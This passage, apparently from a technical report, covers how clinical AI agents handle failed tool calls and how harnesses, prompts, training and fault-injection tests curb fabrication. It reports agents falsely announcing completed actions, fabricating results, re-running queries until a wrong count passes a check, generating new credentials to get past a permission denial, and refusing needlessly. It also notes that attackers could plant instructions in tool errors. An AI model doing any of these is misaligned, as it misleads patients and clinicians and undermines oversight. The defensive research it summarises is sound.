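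The formula is only approximate. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they act on. The model also assumes that the chance of a disease is independent of the harm the disease does. That assumption fails when doctors define the disease by the event they want to prevent, such as a second blood clot. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses the model only to explain how doctors decide, not to recommend what they should do.

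Even so, a rough threshold that clinicians set in advance is better than letting the model decide. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of language models on medical questions, found that models were least likely to withhold an answer when the option for doing so was to seek help from others. Frontier models chose that option about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for an option that admitted uncertainty. A harness that compares the estimated chance of illness with a stored threshold doesn't depend on how the option is phrased.

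### How many times to retry

Retrying makes sense only if a valid result could change what the agent does. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* gives two further thresholds for deciding this. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, a doctor should treat without testing, so a test is useful only between the two.

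If testing with the invented tool had no expense or harm, it would be worthwhile when the patient's chance of illness was between about 0.6% and 32%. Below that range, even a positive result would leave the chance under the 5% referral threshold, and above it, even a negative result would leave the chance over 5%. After an outage the chance is still 10%, which is within the range, so a valid result would be worth having.

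How much it is worth follows from the two options. If the agent refers everyone at once, 90% of the referrals are needless, at an expected cost of 0.90. If it gets a valid result and acts on it, there are two kinds of error:

- The tool misses a tenth of the ill patients, who make up 1% of everyone tested, at a cost of 0.01 × 19 = 0.19.
- It raises a false alarm for a tenth of the well patients, who make up 9% of everyone tested, at a cost of 0.09 × 1 = 0.09.

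The total is 0.28, so a valid result saves 0.62 compared with referring at once.

Now suppose there is a 70% chance that the fault is temporary and, if it is, a 50% chance that each retry works. Out of 100 such outages, 70 are temporary and 30 are lasting. The first retry succeeds in 35 of them, so its expected gain is 0.35 × 0.62 = 0.22. That leaves 35 temporary faults and 30 lasting ones, which means the chance that the fault is temporary has dropped to 54%. Each further failure lowers it again:

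| Retry | Chance that the fault is temporary | Chance that the retry works | Expected gain | Gain minus a delay cost of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 35% | 0.22 | +0.07 |
| Second | 54% | 27% | 0.17 | +0.02 |
| Third | 37% | 18% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

If each retry costs 0.15 units in delay, the harness should retry twice and then the agent should refer the patient.

The retry limit doesn't have to be exactly right. The expected loss, including delay, is 0.90 with no retries, 0.83 with one, 0.82 with two and 0.84 with three. But with five it reaches 0.91, which is worse than referring the patient at once.

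Different assumptions can change the answer considerably:

| Changed assumption | Retries | What the agent does if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Refers |
| Each retry costs 0.10 in delay | 3 | Refers |
| Each retry costs 0.25 in delay | 0 | Refers at once |
| The fault is 90% likely to be temporary | 4 | Refers |
| The fault is 30% likely to be temporary | 0 | Refers at once |
| Missing an ill patient costs 99 | 0 | Refers at once |
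| Missing an ill patient costs 4 | 0 | Continues with the gap stated |

When missing an ill patient is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the referral threshold drops to 1%. After a negative result, the patient would still have a 1.2% chance of being ill, so the agent would refer them anyway and has no reason to wait for the tool. When missing an ill patient is only 4 times as bad, the agent wouldn't refer after an outage, and a retry isn't worth the delay.

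Setting the harm of a delay at 0.15 makes it about a seventh of the harm of a needless referral, which is far too high for a retry that takes two seconds. The harness can make a few quick attempts without the patient noticing. The limit matters more for retries that keep the patient waiting, such as one an hour later.

The calculation is different for an unreadable recording because the chance of illness is already 25%. The expected loss is 0.75 from referring and 0.55 from acting on a valid result, so a valid result reduces the loss by only 0.20. If the delay for a new recording added 0.15, the recording would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 75% chance of being readable. Another thirty seconds with a smartwatch adds much less than that, so it is sensible to ask for one more recording, but the agent shouldn't put off the referral for a long series of them.

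### Announcing only what has happened

An agent can choose the right action and still give a false account of it. In VAmoS Bench, each voice agent could look up customers and change their cards in a real database, and a language model graded the calls by comparing the conversation with the tool calls and their results. Meyer and colleagues ran 3,300 calls and then reviewed the grader's explanations for 1,290 failed criteria. They found at least 27 cases, spread across ten of the eleven agents, in which the agent's words didn't match its actions:

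- In 14, no tool evidence supported the agent's claim.
- In four, the claim contradicted a tool result.
- In nine, the agent announced something too early or misstated the existing situation.

One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one. It had ordered the new card but never tried to cancel the pending one.

These 27 cases are a minimum, because the researchers counted only mismatches that the grader's explanation made explicit. No human checked the grader against a set of correct answers, the callers were simulated, and six of the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, now an old model. The study therefore doesn't show how often a current clinical agent would make this mistake. But falsely telling a patient "I've sent your referral" is the same kind of error as falsely claiming to have cancelled a card.

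Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report on a voice model, sets out a workable rule that the model can say it is starting on a request before it calls the tool, but can report success only after the task is done. Alibaba trains the model on simulated tasks and never rewards a claim of completion before it is true. The scoring software checks tool errors and database changes instead of relying on the conversation. Alibaba didn't test this part of the training separately, so its effect is unknown.

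Under the rule, a clinical agent can say "I'm sending the referral now" before the tool call, but can say "the clinic has received your referral" only after the clinic's system confirms receipt.

### How people respond to expressed uncertainty

An agent without a reading could still offer a hedged guess, such as "I'm not sure, but your rhythm looks normal." In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of wording. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

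| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI (%) | Gave the correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9 | 63.9 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6 | 67.9 |
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 |

The first-person hedge made people less likely to follow the AI and more likely to be right. The impersonal version had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. People who never saw the AI did at least as well as any other group, though the AI search engine was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

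A hedge also left many people believing a false answer. When the AI was wrong and hedged in the first person, participants answered correctly 52.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without the AI. These participants had no personal stake in the questions, and a worried patient may behave differently. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, people's decisions depended on whether the AI confirmed or contradicted their own guess, not on whether the AI was right. A patient who hopes the fluttering is harmless may therefore notice "looks normal" and miss the hedge.

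After a null result, the agent has no evidence about the patient's rhythm, so it should leave out the guess rather than hedge it. Hedging makes sense when the agent has some evidence for its answer.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers from a language model, with its uncertainty marked in different ways. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step cut the share of questions on which people opened a linked source from 55.7% to 31.8%. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. A patient message should therefore state in words what is missing rather than rely on a confidence score.

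General warnings have a different weakness. A patient who has read that AI makes mistakes still doesn't know that the classifier failed on this recording. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of language models. Among 500 participants, the cards lowered trust in AI health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, but they didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on it.

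Patients may well dislike being told that a tool failed. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate AI responses to general questions. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Tuning an agent on satisfaction scores alone could therefore favour fabricating an answer over admitting failure.

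Briefly explaining refusals helped, but only when they were rare. Explanations raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when two of 18 responses were refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when four were, a difference that could be due to chance. The refusals in this test offered no next step, so patients may respond better to a message that gives them something useful to do.

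### Wording the messages

Doctors also have to tell patients when they don't know something. The UK's General Medical Council advises them to explain when they are uncertain about a diagnosis, according to *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*. Some doctors don't mention their uncertainty because they don't want to worry the patient, while others explain it for the same reason. *Development and Validation of the Emergency Department Transitions Measure* notes that patients who don't know about the uncertainty may ignore dangerous symptoms, and frightened patients may seek care they don't need.

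Doctors often tell patients to come back if they get worse without explaining why. In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, most doctors gave this advice but didn't mention that the diagnosis might be wrong. An agent that has no test result should give both the advice and the reason for it, which is that the result is missing.

*Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty* recommends telling patients about the limits of their tests, what to watch for, how soon to expect improvement, and when and how to call. Its authors found little evidence for any particular wording, so they relied on commentaries and expert interviews. For a failed tool, a message to the patient needs to cover five points:

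- what the agent tried
- what it still doesn't know
- that this is not a normal result
- what the patient should do now
- which symptoms mean emergency care

Suppose the classifier's server is down, two retries have failed, and the patient with palpitations has no emergency symptoms. The agent could write:

> I couldn't get a reading from your watch ECG. I tried three times, but the software that reads it isn't working. I don't know whether your heart rhythm is normal, and the lack of a reading doesn't mean that it is.
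>
> Please phone your clinic today and ask for an ECG. Keep the recording from your watch, because a doctor may be able to read it.
>
> Call emergency services straight away if you get chest pain, faint or feel about to faint, or have serious trouble breathing.

A clinician should approve the list of symptoms and the time limit for each condition the agent handles. The list can come last here because the agent has already asked about those symptoms, but it should come first if the patient hasn't answered. It should also tell the patient what to do if each symptom appears. In the recorded consultations studied for *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care*, British family doctors usually told patients which symptoms to watch for and what to do if one appeared, but they sometimes left out what to do.

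It is safer to fix most of this wording in advance and let the harness fill in details such as the number of attempts. Patients most need a clear account of what the agent doesn't know when their case is severe or they sound anxious. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier work by Jackson and colleagues, who found that language models were less likely to explain probabilities in those situations.

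The clinician needs different information. For the same patient, the agent could write:

> Please read the attached smartwatch ECG today and decide whether the patient needs a 12-lead ECG. Nobody has interpreted it, and there is no automated reading because a server fault made the rhythm classifier unavailable at 13:20, 13:22 and 13:27. We have no information about the quality of the recording. The patient has had palpitations since lunchtime and recorded the 30-second ECG at 13:12. At 13:19 they reported no chest pain, fainting or serious trouble breathing. They don't know whether they have ever had atrial fibrillation. I have told them that there is no result and asked them to phone you today.

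The first line prevents a busy reader from assuming that somebody has already checked the attached ECG. Mentioning the server fault makes clear that the missing reading isn't evidence for or against an abnormal rhythm. The message also keeps "doesn't know" separate from "no", and repeats what the agent told the patient so that the clinic doesn't accidentally contradict it.

If the clinic's system confirms that the message has arrived, the agent can tell the patient so. It should still ask them to phone, because a delivered message may sit unread until the next day.

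## Getting the agent to take the right action

A list of actions to try in order helps only if the agent follows it. A builder can describe the list in the prompt, train the model to follow it, or have the harness enforce it. Prompting takes the least work but often has only a weak effect. In RetryRealistic, for example, telling agents to report unavailable data reduced fabrications by only about a fifth.

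Sajib Acharjee Dip, Brian Ouyang and Lala Motlhabi made the most direct comparison of these options in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They used SilentGuard, a harness they built to check the counts a database returns and withhold any that fail.

### Checking a count

Suppose a doctor asks an agent how many of a clinic's patients on warfarin smoke. SilentGuard runs the query and then sends two more of its own, for the patients on warfarin who don't smoke and for all patients on warfarin. On a working server,

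N(warfarin and smoker) + N(warfarin and not smoker) = N(warfarin).

These invented numbers show what the check can and can't detect:

| What the server does | Smokers | Non-smokers | Sum | All on warfarin | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 60 | 140 | 200 | 200 | Passes |
| Ignores the smoking filter | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 | Fails |
| Counts 30 former smokers as smokers | 90 | 110 | 200 | 200 | Passes, but the count is wrong |
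| Works, but 30 patients have no smoking status | 60 | 110 | 170 | 200 | Fails, but the count is right |

If the server ignores the smoking filter, the agent receives "200" with a success code and has no reason to doubt it. The extra queries expose the mistake. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in the question, so it would also detect if the server ignored the warfarin filter.

The check can't detect a server that makes the same mistake in every query, as with the former smokers. It can also reject a correct count when the record has missing values. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that fields with missing values need a third count, of patients whose status is unknown, but SilentGuard doesn't include one. A hospital version would need it because smoking status and many other fields are often blank.

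Ten of 15 public research databases ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned an unfiltered count with a success code. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

When a count fails the check, SilentGuard repeats the query once. If the new count also fails, the harness removes the count from the result and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined. The harness rejects up to two answers that contain an unchecked count, then gives the "cannot be determined" answer itself.

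### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 synthetic records. In the faulted runs, the server made the same silent mistake on every call.

| What the agent had | Wrong with a fault (%) | Correct with a fault (%) | Correct without a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74.0 | 16.4 | 84.9 |
| Permission to say "cannot be determined", but no check | 73.3 | 16.4 | 86.1 |
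| A warning from the check | 70.1 | 14.1 | 86.3 |
| The warning and the permission | 18.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 |
| SilentGuard, which withholds the count | 1.7 | 2.4 | 84.9 |

The paper attributes these differences to evidence that the count is wrong, permission to leave the question unanswered, and enforcement by the harness.

Permission had almost no effect without evidence, because a wrong count looks like any other number. A second language model acting as a judge had the same problem. When the judge was given only the question and the response, 70.8% of answers were wrong even if the harness blocked every count the judge flagged. When the judge was also given the results of the extra queries, 6.1% were wrong after blocking.

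Showing the judge the extra queries also did little when it could only advise. 71.2% of answers were still wrong, and agents reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs the judge had flagged. The agents had noticed the problem. After a warning from the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

Permission made the warning far more effective, but the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59% across models. With SilentGuard, no model's rate exceeded 4%.

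Hiding a failed count from the agent matters as well as rejecting it. When another version of the harness accepted only counts that had passed a check but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong (24.8% for one model). In about half of those wrong answers, the agent had kept changing the query until a different count passed, then reported that count. A clinical agent might similarly widen a search for this week's potassium result until it finds one from last year.

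### Support for an explicit action

Comparing the two warning conditions gives the best evidence so far for telling an agent explicitly what it can do when a result has failed. Both conditions used the same models, questions and check, and adding permission to say that a count was unknown cut wrong answers by 52 percentage points. The models already said so in 15.9% of faulted runs with the warning alone, but they did it much more often once the prompt presented it as an acceptable answer.

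The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of permission, because the models were also told in the same text that a successful response could contain wrong data. The permission was also given as a sentence in a prompt rather than as a named action with its own conditions and log entry. A named action would presumably work at least as well, but nobody has tested one this way.

Some stronger models needed enforcement too. Dip and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model by December 2026:

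| Wrong with a fault (%) | No safeguard | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 53.9 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 63.2 | 45.1 | 1.4 |

The warning and permission also made these models refuse needlessly. When nothing was wrong, their average accuracy was 92.1% with no safeguard, 78.7% with the warning and permission, and 98.1% with SilentGuard. Asking the models to run the count check themselves lowered it to 20.4%. An explicit option to abstain is therefore safer when the harness, rather than the model, decides whether there is a reason to use it.

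### Abstaining is not recovering

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. With a fault, correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of an error. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, SilentGuard does better than no safeguard when

2.4 − 1.7λ > 16.4 − 74.0λ, so λ > 0.19.

Withholding an answer is worthwhile here if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Most wrong clinical answers surely do more harm than that.

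Recovering automatically is riskier. A version that recalculated the count by another route got 57.3% of answers right on the faults it was built for. The researchers then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 36 questions on each without a language model:

| New faults, 216 questions | Correct | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Automatic recalculation | 79 | 102 | 35 |

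Of the recalculated counts, 49 were wrong but were labeled as verified by the harness. A clinician would have less reason to question such a number than an unlabeled one.

Agents recovered much more often when the harness could show them what was wrong with the request. In a separate test on nine public databases, the documentation gave one filter a slightly wrong name. Without a safeguard, agents answered 3.5% of questions correctly and 89.8% wrongly. With SilentGuard, they answered 69.5% correctly and 21.3% wrongly. This gain came from a simpler check of the request's filter names against the database's published list. If a name is invalid, the harness rejects the request and the agent can rewrite it.

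None of this shows that a harness can detect a wrong diagnosis. An ECG classifier that returns "sinus rhythm" has no opposite query whose answer must add up with the first. Some clinical values do have exact relations, such as a heart rate of 75 beats per minute and an average of 800 milliseconds between beats, but the rhythm could still be abnormal even if those two numbers agree. The experiment applies more directly to a null, because the missing value is already evidence that there is no finding. The harness can act on it without an extra query.

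### When a prompt is enough

Prompts look more effective in ToolMaze, a general benchmark. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 400 tasks with simulated tools for things like travel, shopping and office work. In each faulted run, one or more tools failed, either silently or with an explicit error, and either once or permanently. An agent counted as recovering if it retried after a temporary fault, found another way to do the task, or stopped because there was none.

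The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with one that warned of tool failures. The second prompt told agents to check whether each result made sense and to stop and report the failed step if nothing else could complete it. With that prompt, the models' average recovery rates were:

| Kind of failure | Temporary (%) | Permanent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4 | 38.1 |
| Silent failure | 27.7 | 17.6 |

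The prompt improved every model's overall score, by 1.5 to 20.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43.3% of the tasks that had a temporary silent failure, up from 6.8%. In the SilentGuard test, however, a cautionary prompt made almost no difference. The results probably differ because many of ToolMaze's silent failures contain a clue, such as a missing field, a physical impossibility or an answer about something else. A prompt can make an agent look for such clues, but some wrong results, such as an incorrect count of 200 smokers, don't contain any.

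The outcome monitors from Panthi and Abdelfattah have the same limit. In a simulated shop, their warnings raised task completion by 14.0 and 12.0 points for the two models tested. The warnings helped when an order had an impossible status but made no measurable difference when its totals didn't add up. When Dip and colleagues tried the same kind of monitor on wrong counts, its rules fired in only 3.5% of faulted runs, and 72.2% of answers were wrong.

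Instructing a clinical agent to check results may help it catch an implausible potassium of 41, but it won't help when the tool returns another patient's normal potassium of 4.1. To catch that error, the harness has to compare the patient identifiers. In Zhan and colleagues' hospital-record test, MedGuard usually did better than a checklist in the prompt.

### Where the agent reads the error

Even an explicit error can lead to different actions depending on where it appears. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this on 13 open models. They sorted errors into four kinds, to which the table adds clinical examples:

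| Kind of error | Clinical example | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The ECG classifier's server is briefly unavailable | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | The record search needs the field name `subject` | Call again with the correction |
| Unrecoverable | The agent has no permission to read the chart | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | The tool can't find a file | Depends on the context |

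Errors normally appear in the tool result. When a transient error appeared there without advice about what to do, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. Those five models almost always acted correctly when the same error text was in a note in the user's message instead of the tool result. Adding a sentence of advice, such as that a retry should work, also helped most models.

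Moving the error had a side effect in Llama models. The note replaced the failed call in the conversation, and Llama 3.1 8B then kept calling the tool after unrecoverable errors. Even when the note told the model not to call any tool again, the model stopped in none of 60 cases. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. Llama 3.3 70B stopped 95% of the time with the original error, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the call kept and the note in a new message.

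Woo and colleagues then built software that detects errors, classifies them and adds the note in a new message. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, the software raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary faults, where Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3% to 43%.

The software had to infer the type of error from its wording, and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. An alternative that received the exact fault type did 16.8 and 18.5 points better in the two size groups, even though it left its advice in the tool result. This is a good reason for clinical tools to return a reason code that the harness can use.

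There was no measurable gain on Kraishan's test, which mixes visible failures with silently altered values. Even for the visible failures, the pass rate fell by 1.1 points for the smaller models and rose by 0.5 points for the larger ones. The test scores the final state of a long task, and one better decision may not change that state. The software also classified a missing tool as ambiguous and gave no advice about it.

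A small test with a coding agent measured fabrication more directly. The agent had to fetch data and write a result file, but the data service denied it access. Without the note, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file with made-up contents in 5. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. The test covered only six tasks, each run with two models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

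The method needs precautions in a clinical agent. Advice to retry could duplicate a prescription, so Woo and colleagues would limit it to calls that are safe to repeat. Text from a tool may also carry more authority when it appears in a user's message, and an attacker could exploit this by putting instructions in an error. The harness should also label the note clearly in the log so that nobody thinks the patient wrote it.

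### Training on recoveries

Recovery seems to improve more slowly with model size than performance on ordinary tasks. Across six open models on ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 more points of task success when nothing failed, but only 4.9 more points of recovery. Six models of different designs are too few to establish a general rule, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that recovery may need its own training.

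*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than 50,000 examples of tool use, about 80% of which contained a failure and a recovery written by GPT-5. When a tool fails while the trained model is working, the software also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and gives the model the matching recovery action.

With Gemma 3 12B, the agent recovered from 89.68% of failures, up from 23.75% (the abstract gives 89.86%). Two other conditions show that training accounts for only part of that increase. In one, the trained model worked without the stored actions. In the other, the model had no recovery training, but a second model detected errors and chose from a list of suitable actions.

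| Gemma 3 12B, failures recovered (%) | No recovery actions supplied | Recovery actions supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Without recovery training | 23.8 | 76.3 |
| With recovery training | 61.4 | 89.7 |

Supplying the actions helped more than training did, as it did for the other three models. The comparison is rough because a second model helped the untrained agent but not the trained one. It still supports giving an agent a concrete list of actions, even if the builder can't train the model.

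False claims of success also fell from 71.0% of failures to 17.5%, which would still be far too high for a clinical agent. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained models may partly have learned behavior that GPT-5 scores highly.

Some of PALADIN's recoveries would be wrong in a hospital. One rule allows the agent to convert a value to the expected type when the tool returns text instead of a number. A laboratory might report a troponin level as "<0.01", meaning too low to measure, and converting that to 0.01 would present a detection limit as a measured value. In PALADIN's main table, the agent is supposed to stop and report a denied permission, but in a longer example it generates new credentials if the denial persists. A clinical agent shouldn't try to get around a restriction on a patient's chart.

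### What a reward encourages when no answer is available

A model trained on examples, like PALADIN's, learns to do whatever the examples do when recovery is impossible. Some of PALADIN's examples end with an honest explanation of the failure, which is the right behaviour to copy. PALADIN also states its goal as a formula, which subtracts a score that rises as false claims of success become rarer. Read literally, the formula rewards false claims. This looks like a mistake, and the training doesn't use the formula.

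The reward matters more in reinforcement learning because the model tries different answers and repeats those that score well. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that consults two AI tools about a chest X-ray. When the tools disagree, the agent tries trusting one or the other and gradually learns which is more reliable for each type of question.

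On 618 multiple-choice questions, the trained agent was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the better tool alone and 69.3% for an untrained agent that used both tools. When the tools disagreed and at least one was right, the trained agent chose the right answer in 63.8% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the untrained agent. This is evidence that an agent can learn the strengths of its tools from experience. But a hospital that updates one of the tools may have to repeat the training, because the tools' relative strengths may have changed.

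The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for each of two formatting requirements. A well-formatted answer with a chance *p* of being correct earns *p* + 0.2 on average, while a well-formatted "I can't tell" earns 0.2, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. This reward would train the agent to pick an answer even if both tools returned nothing.

A different reward could make abstaining worthwhile. Leaving out the formatting points, suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. The agent should answer only if

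*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With *c* = 4, an agent should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. One that chooses correctly in 63.8% of disagreements would do better to pass a typical disagreement to a radiologist. The value 4 is only an illustration, and clinicians would have to set the real penalty for each kind of error.

ToolMaze is a benchmark, but its recovery score would make a better starting point for a reward because it counts a justified stop as a recovery. If unjustified stops earned the same credit, the agent could learn to give up on tasks it could have finished. Relign avoids this by ranking a correct tool call above its fallback actions.

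The SilentGuard study offers a warning about rewarding recovery too eagerly. Dip and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini on one kind of fault, showing it the harness's warning each time. Some versions learned to refuse and others to repair the count. On kinds of fault that weren't in the training, wrong answers with the model's normal random variation were:

| Training of Phi-4-mini | Wrong on new kinds of fault (%) |
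|---|---|
| None | 72.8 |
| Learned to refuse | 6.1 |
| Learned to repair | 90.0 |

A second small model, Mistral 7B, showed the same difference between learning to refuse and learning to repair. A model can admit that a value is unavailable in much the same way for every fault, but the right repair depends on what went wrong. The model that learned to refuse still relied on the harness's warning, and it gave a wrong answer every time a server's mistakes were consistent enough to pass the check.

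### Which method for which action

No study has compared prompts, training and enforcement for each of the seven failure-response actions in a clinical agent, so the following division is an inference from the general studies.

| Action | Suggested method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Harness | Code can count attempts and block a repeat that might duplicate an order |
| Repair the request | Harness, then model | The harness identifies the invalid field and the model rewrites the call |
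| Use another tool | Harness, then model | The harness lists the tools that are working, and training can help the model choose between tools that disagree |
| Ask the patient | Prompt and training | The right question depends on what the patient has already said |
| Continue with the gap stated | Harness, then model | The harness withholds the failed value and the model answers the rest |
| Escalate | Harness for fixed triggers, model for the rest | Code can apply a referral threshold, but the model may have to recognise a symptom in the patient's own words |
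| Stop | Harness | A denied permission or an unconfirmed order shouldn't depend on the model's willingness to give up |

The harness should withhold a value only when the check that flagged it is very unlikely to raise a false alarm. SilentGuard estimates how often each check does so. For a rule learned from *n* normal results, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). SilentGuard withholds the value only if the estimate is 1% or less, which takes at least 98 normal results, and otherwise shows the value with a warning. In a clinic, the harness should never give the model a result with the wrong patient identifier as this patient's result. It should show an unusually high potassium with a warning, because the value may be real and the patient may need urgent treatment.

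Enforcing an honest answer is harder in a conversation than in a database test. SilentGuard can compare the number in an answer with the counts that passed, but simple code can't reliably recognise every way of telling a patient that their heart is fine. The safest solution is for the harness, rather than the model, to write the sentence about the missing result. If the ECG classifier returns null, the harness could insert "I couldn't get a reading, so I don't know whether your heart rhythm is normal", and let the model write only the question that follows, such as whether the patient can take another recording. If the patient replies "just tell me yes or no", the harness would repeat the same sentence.

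## Testing the response to failure before and after release

A builder can't tell from the code alone whether a harness will prevent every silent fallback, so someone has to make the tools fail on purpose and check what the agent does. No study seems to have validated a complete procedure for this in clinical agents. The procedure below combines ordinary safety engineering with lessons from the fault-injection studies.

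1. List how a patient could come to harm if each tool failed.
2. Write test cases, each with the right advice and the right final state of the record.
3. Have clinicians set limits for each measure before anyone sees a result.
4. Run each case with working tools, then again with a failed result at a set point.
5. Score what the agent told the user separately from what it did to the record.
6. Check the scoring against answers that people have labelled.
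7. Repeat the test whenever the model, prompt, harness or a tool changes, and monitor the agent after release.

### Listing the hazards

Aftab's University of York thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (2025), traces harm through four steps. A fault is a defect, such as a bug or a broken microphone. It can cause a failure, in which the system doesn't do its job. The failure can create a hazard, a potential source of harm to a patient, and harm follows if nothing stops it. For the patient with palpitations, the loose watch strap is the fault, the null tool result is the failure, the statement "no abnormality was found" is the hazard and an untreated arrhythmia is the harm.

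Aftab sorts the failures of conversational agents into software, hardware, user and environment failures. The closest to a failed tool call are "network disruption", which cuts the agent off from its back-end services, and "fail-slow" behaviour, in which the network gets gradually worse without disconnecting. The list has no entry for a null result or for another patient's blood test. Aftab built it for older agents that pass each message through a fixed series of components, and warns that it may not cover every failure of systems based on large language models. A reviewer should therefore add the six kinds of failed result to the list.

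The method transfers better than the list. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each function of a system and ask what would happen. SHARD, a related method for software, also covers wrong values and bad timing. For a clinical agent's tools, the result might look like this:

| Guide word | Failure | Hazard | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
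| No | The ECG classifier returns null | The agent calls the rhythm normal | A stroke from untreated atrial fibrillation |
| Less | A potassium search returns only the first page | A doctor believes the highest value was 4.9 | A dangerous potassium level goes untreated |
| More | A timed-out prescription goes through twice | The chart contains a duplicate order | An overdose |
| Late | The interaction checker takes ten minutes | The patient takes ibuprofen before the warning arrives | Bleeding |
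| Wrong value | A search returns someone else's kidney function | The agent recommends too high a dose | Drug poisoning |

Each row should lead to at least one test case. The list should also include hazards that arise when the agent does nothing. Aftab analysed "incorrect dose" and "failure to provide a dose" as separate hazards for an agent that helps with insulin doses in pregnancy. An agent that refused every request would never give an incorrect dose, but its patients would go without insulin advice.

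### Breaking the tools

Each tool should return each kind of failed result that it could produce in practice, some of them once and some on every call. The point in the conversation matters too, so the reviewer should fix it in advance. Useful points are:

- the first call, when the agent knows only the patient's question
- a later call, when earlier results give the agent material for a guess
- the retry after a failure
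- the call that is supposed to alert a clinician

Some test cases should combine a failed result with a difficult patient. Aftab recommends testing realistic combinations because a speech recogniser may cope with an accent or a noisy room but fail when the two occur together. For a clinical agent, the equivalent is a null result followed by a patient saying "just tell me, yes or no". That kind of demand produced most of the false claims of success in Zhu and colleagues' test of stronger models.

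The same cases also need at least as many fault-free runs as faulted ones. These runs show how often the agent reports a problem that isn't there, as Kraishan's agents did in 26.8% of fault-free trials. The log should record whether each fault occurred, because a run in which the agent never calls the broken tool shouldn't count as a pass.

The test must also hide its answers from the agent. In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 tasks with real patient data, such as correcting an X-ray report. They kept the correct answers and scoring code in a separate program, turned off web search and replaced revealing file names with neutral ones. A recording named `null_test_07` would similarly give away a failure test.

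An agent can also pass a test by guessing. If every test patient with an unreadable ECG has a normal heart, an agent that makes up a normal finding will be right every time. Liu and colleagues bundle several questions into one task and require every answer to be correct, so an agent rarely passes by luck. In a failure test, the reviewer should vary the hidden diagnosis and count an unsupported finding as a fabrication even if it is true.

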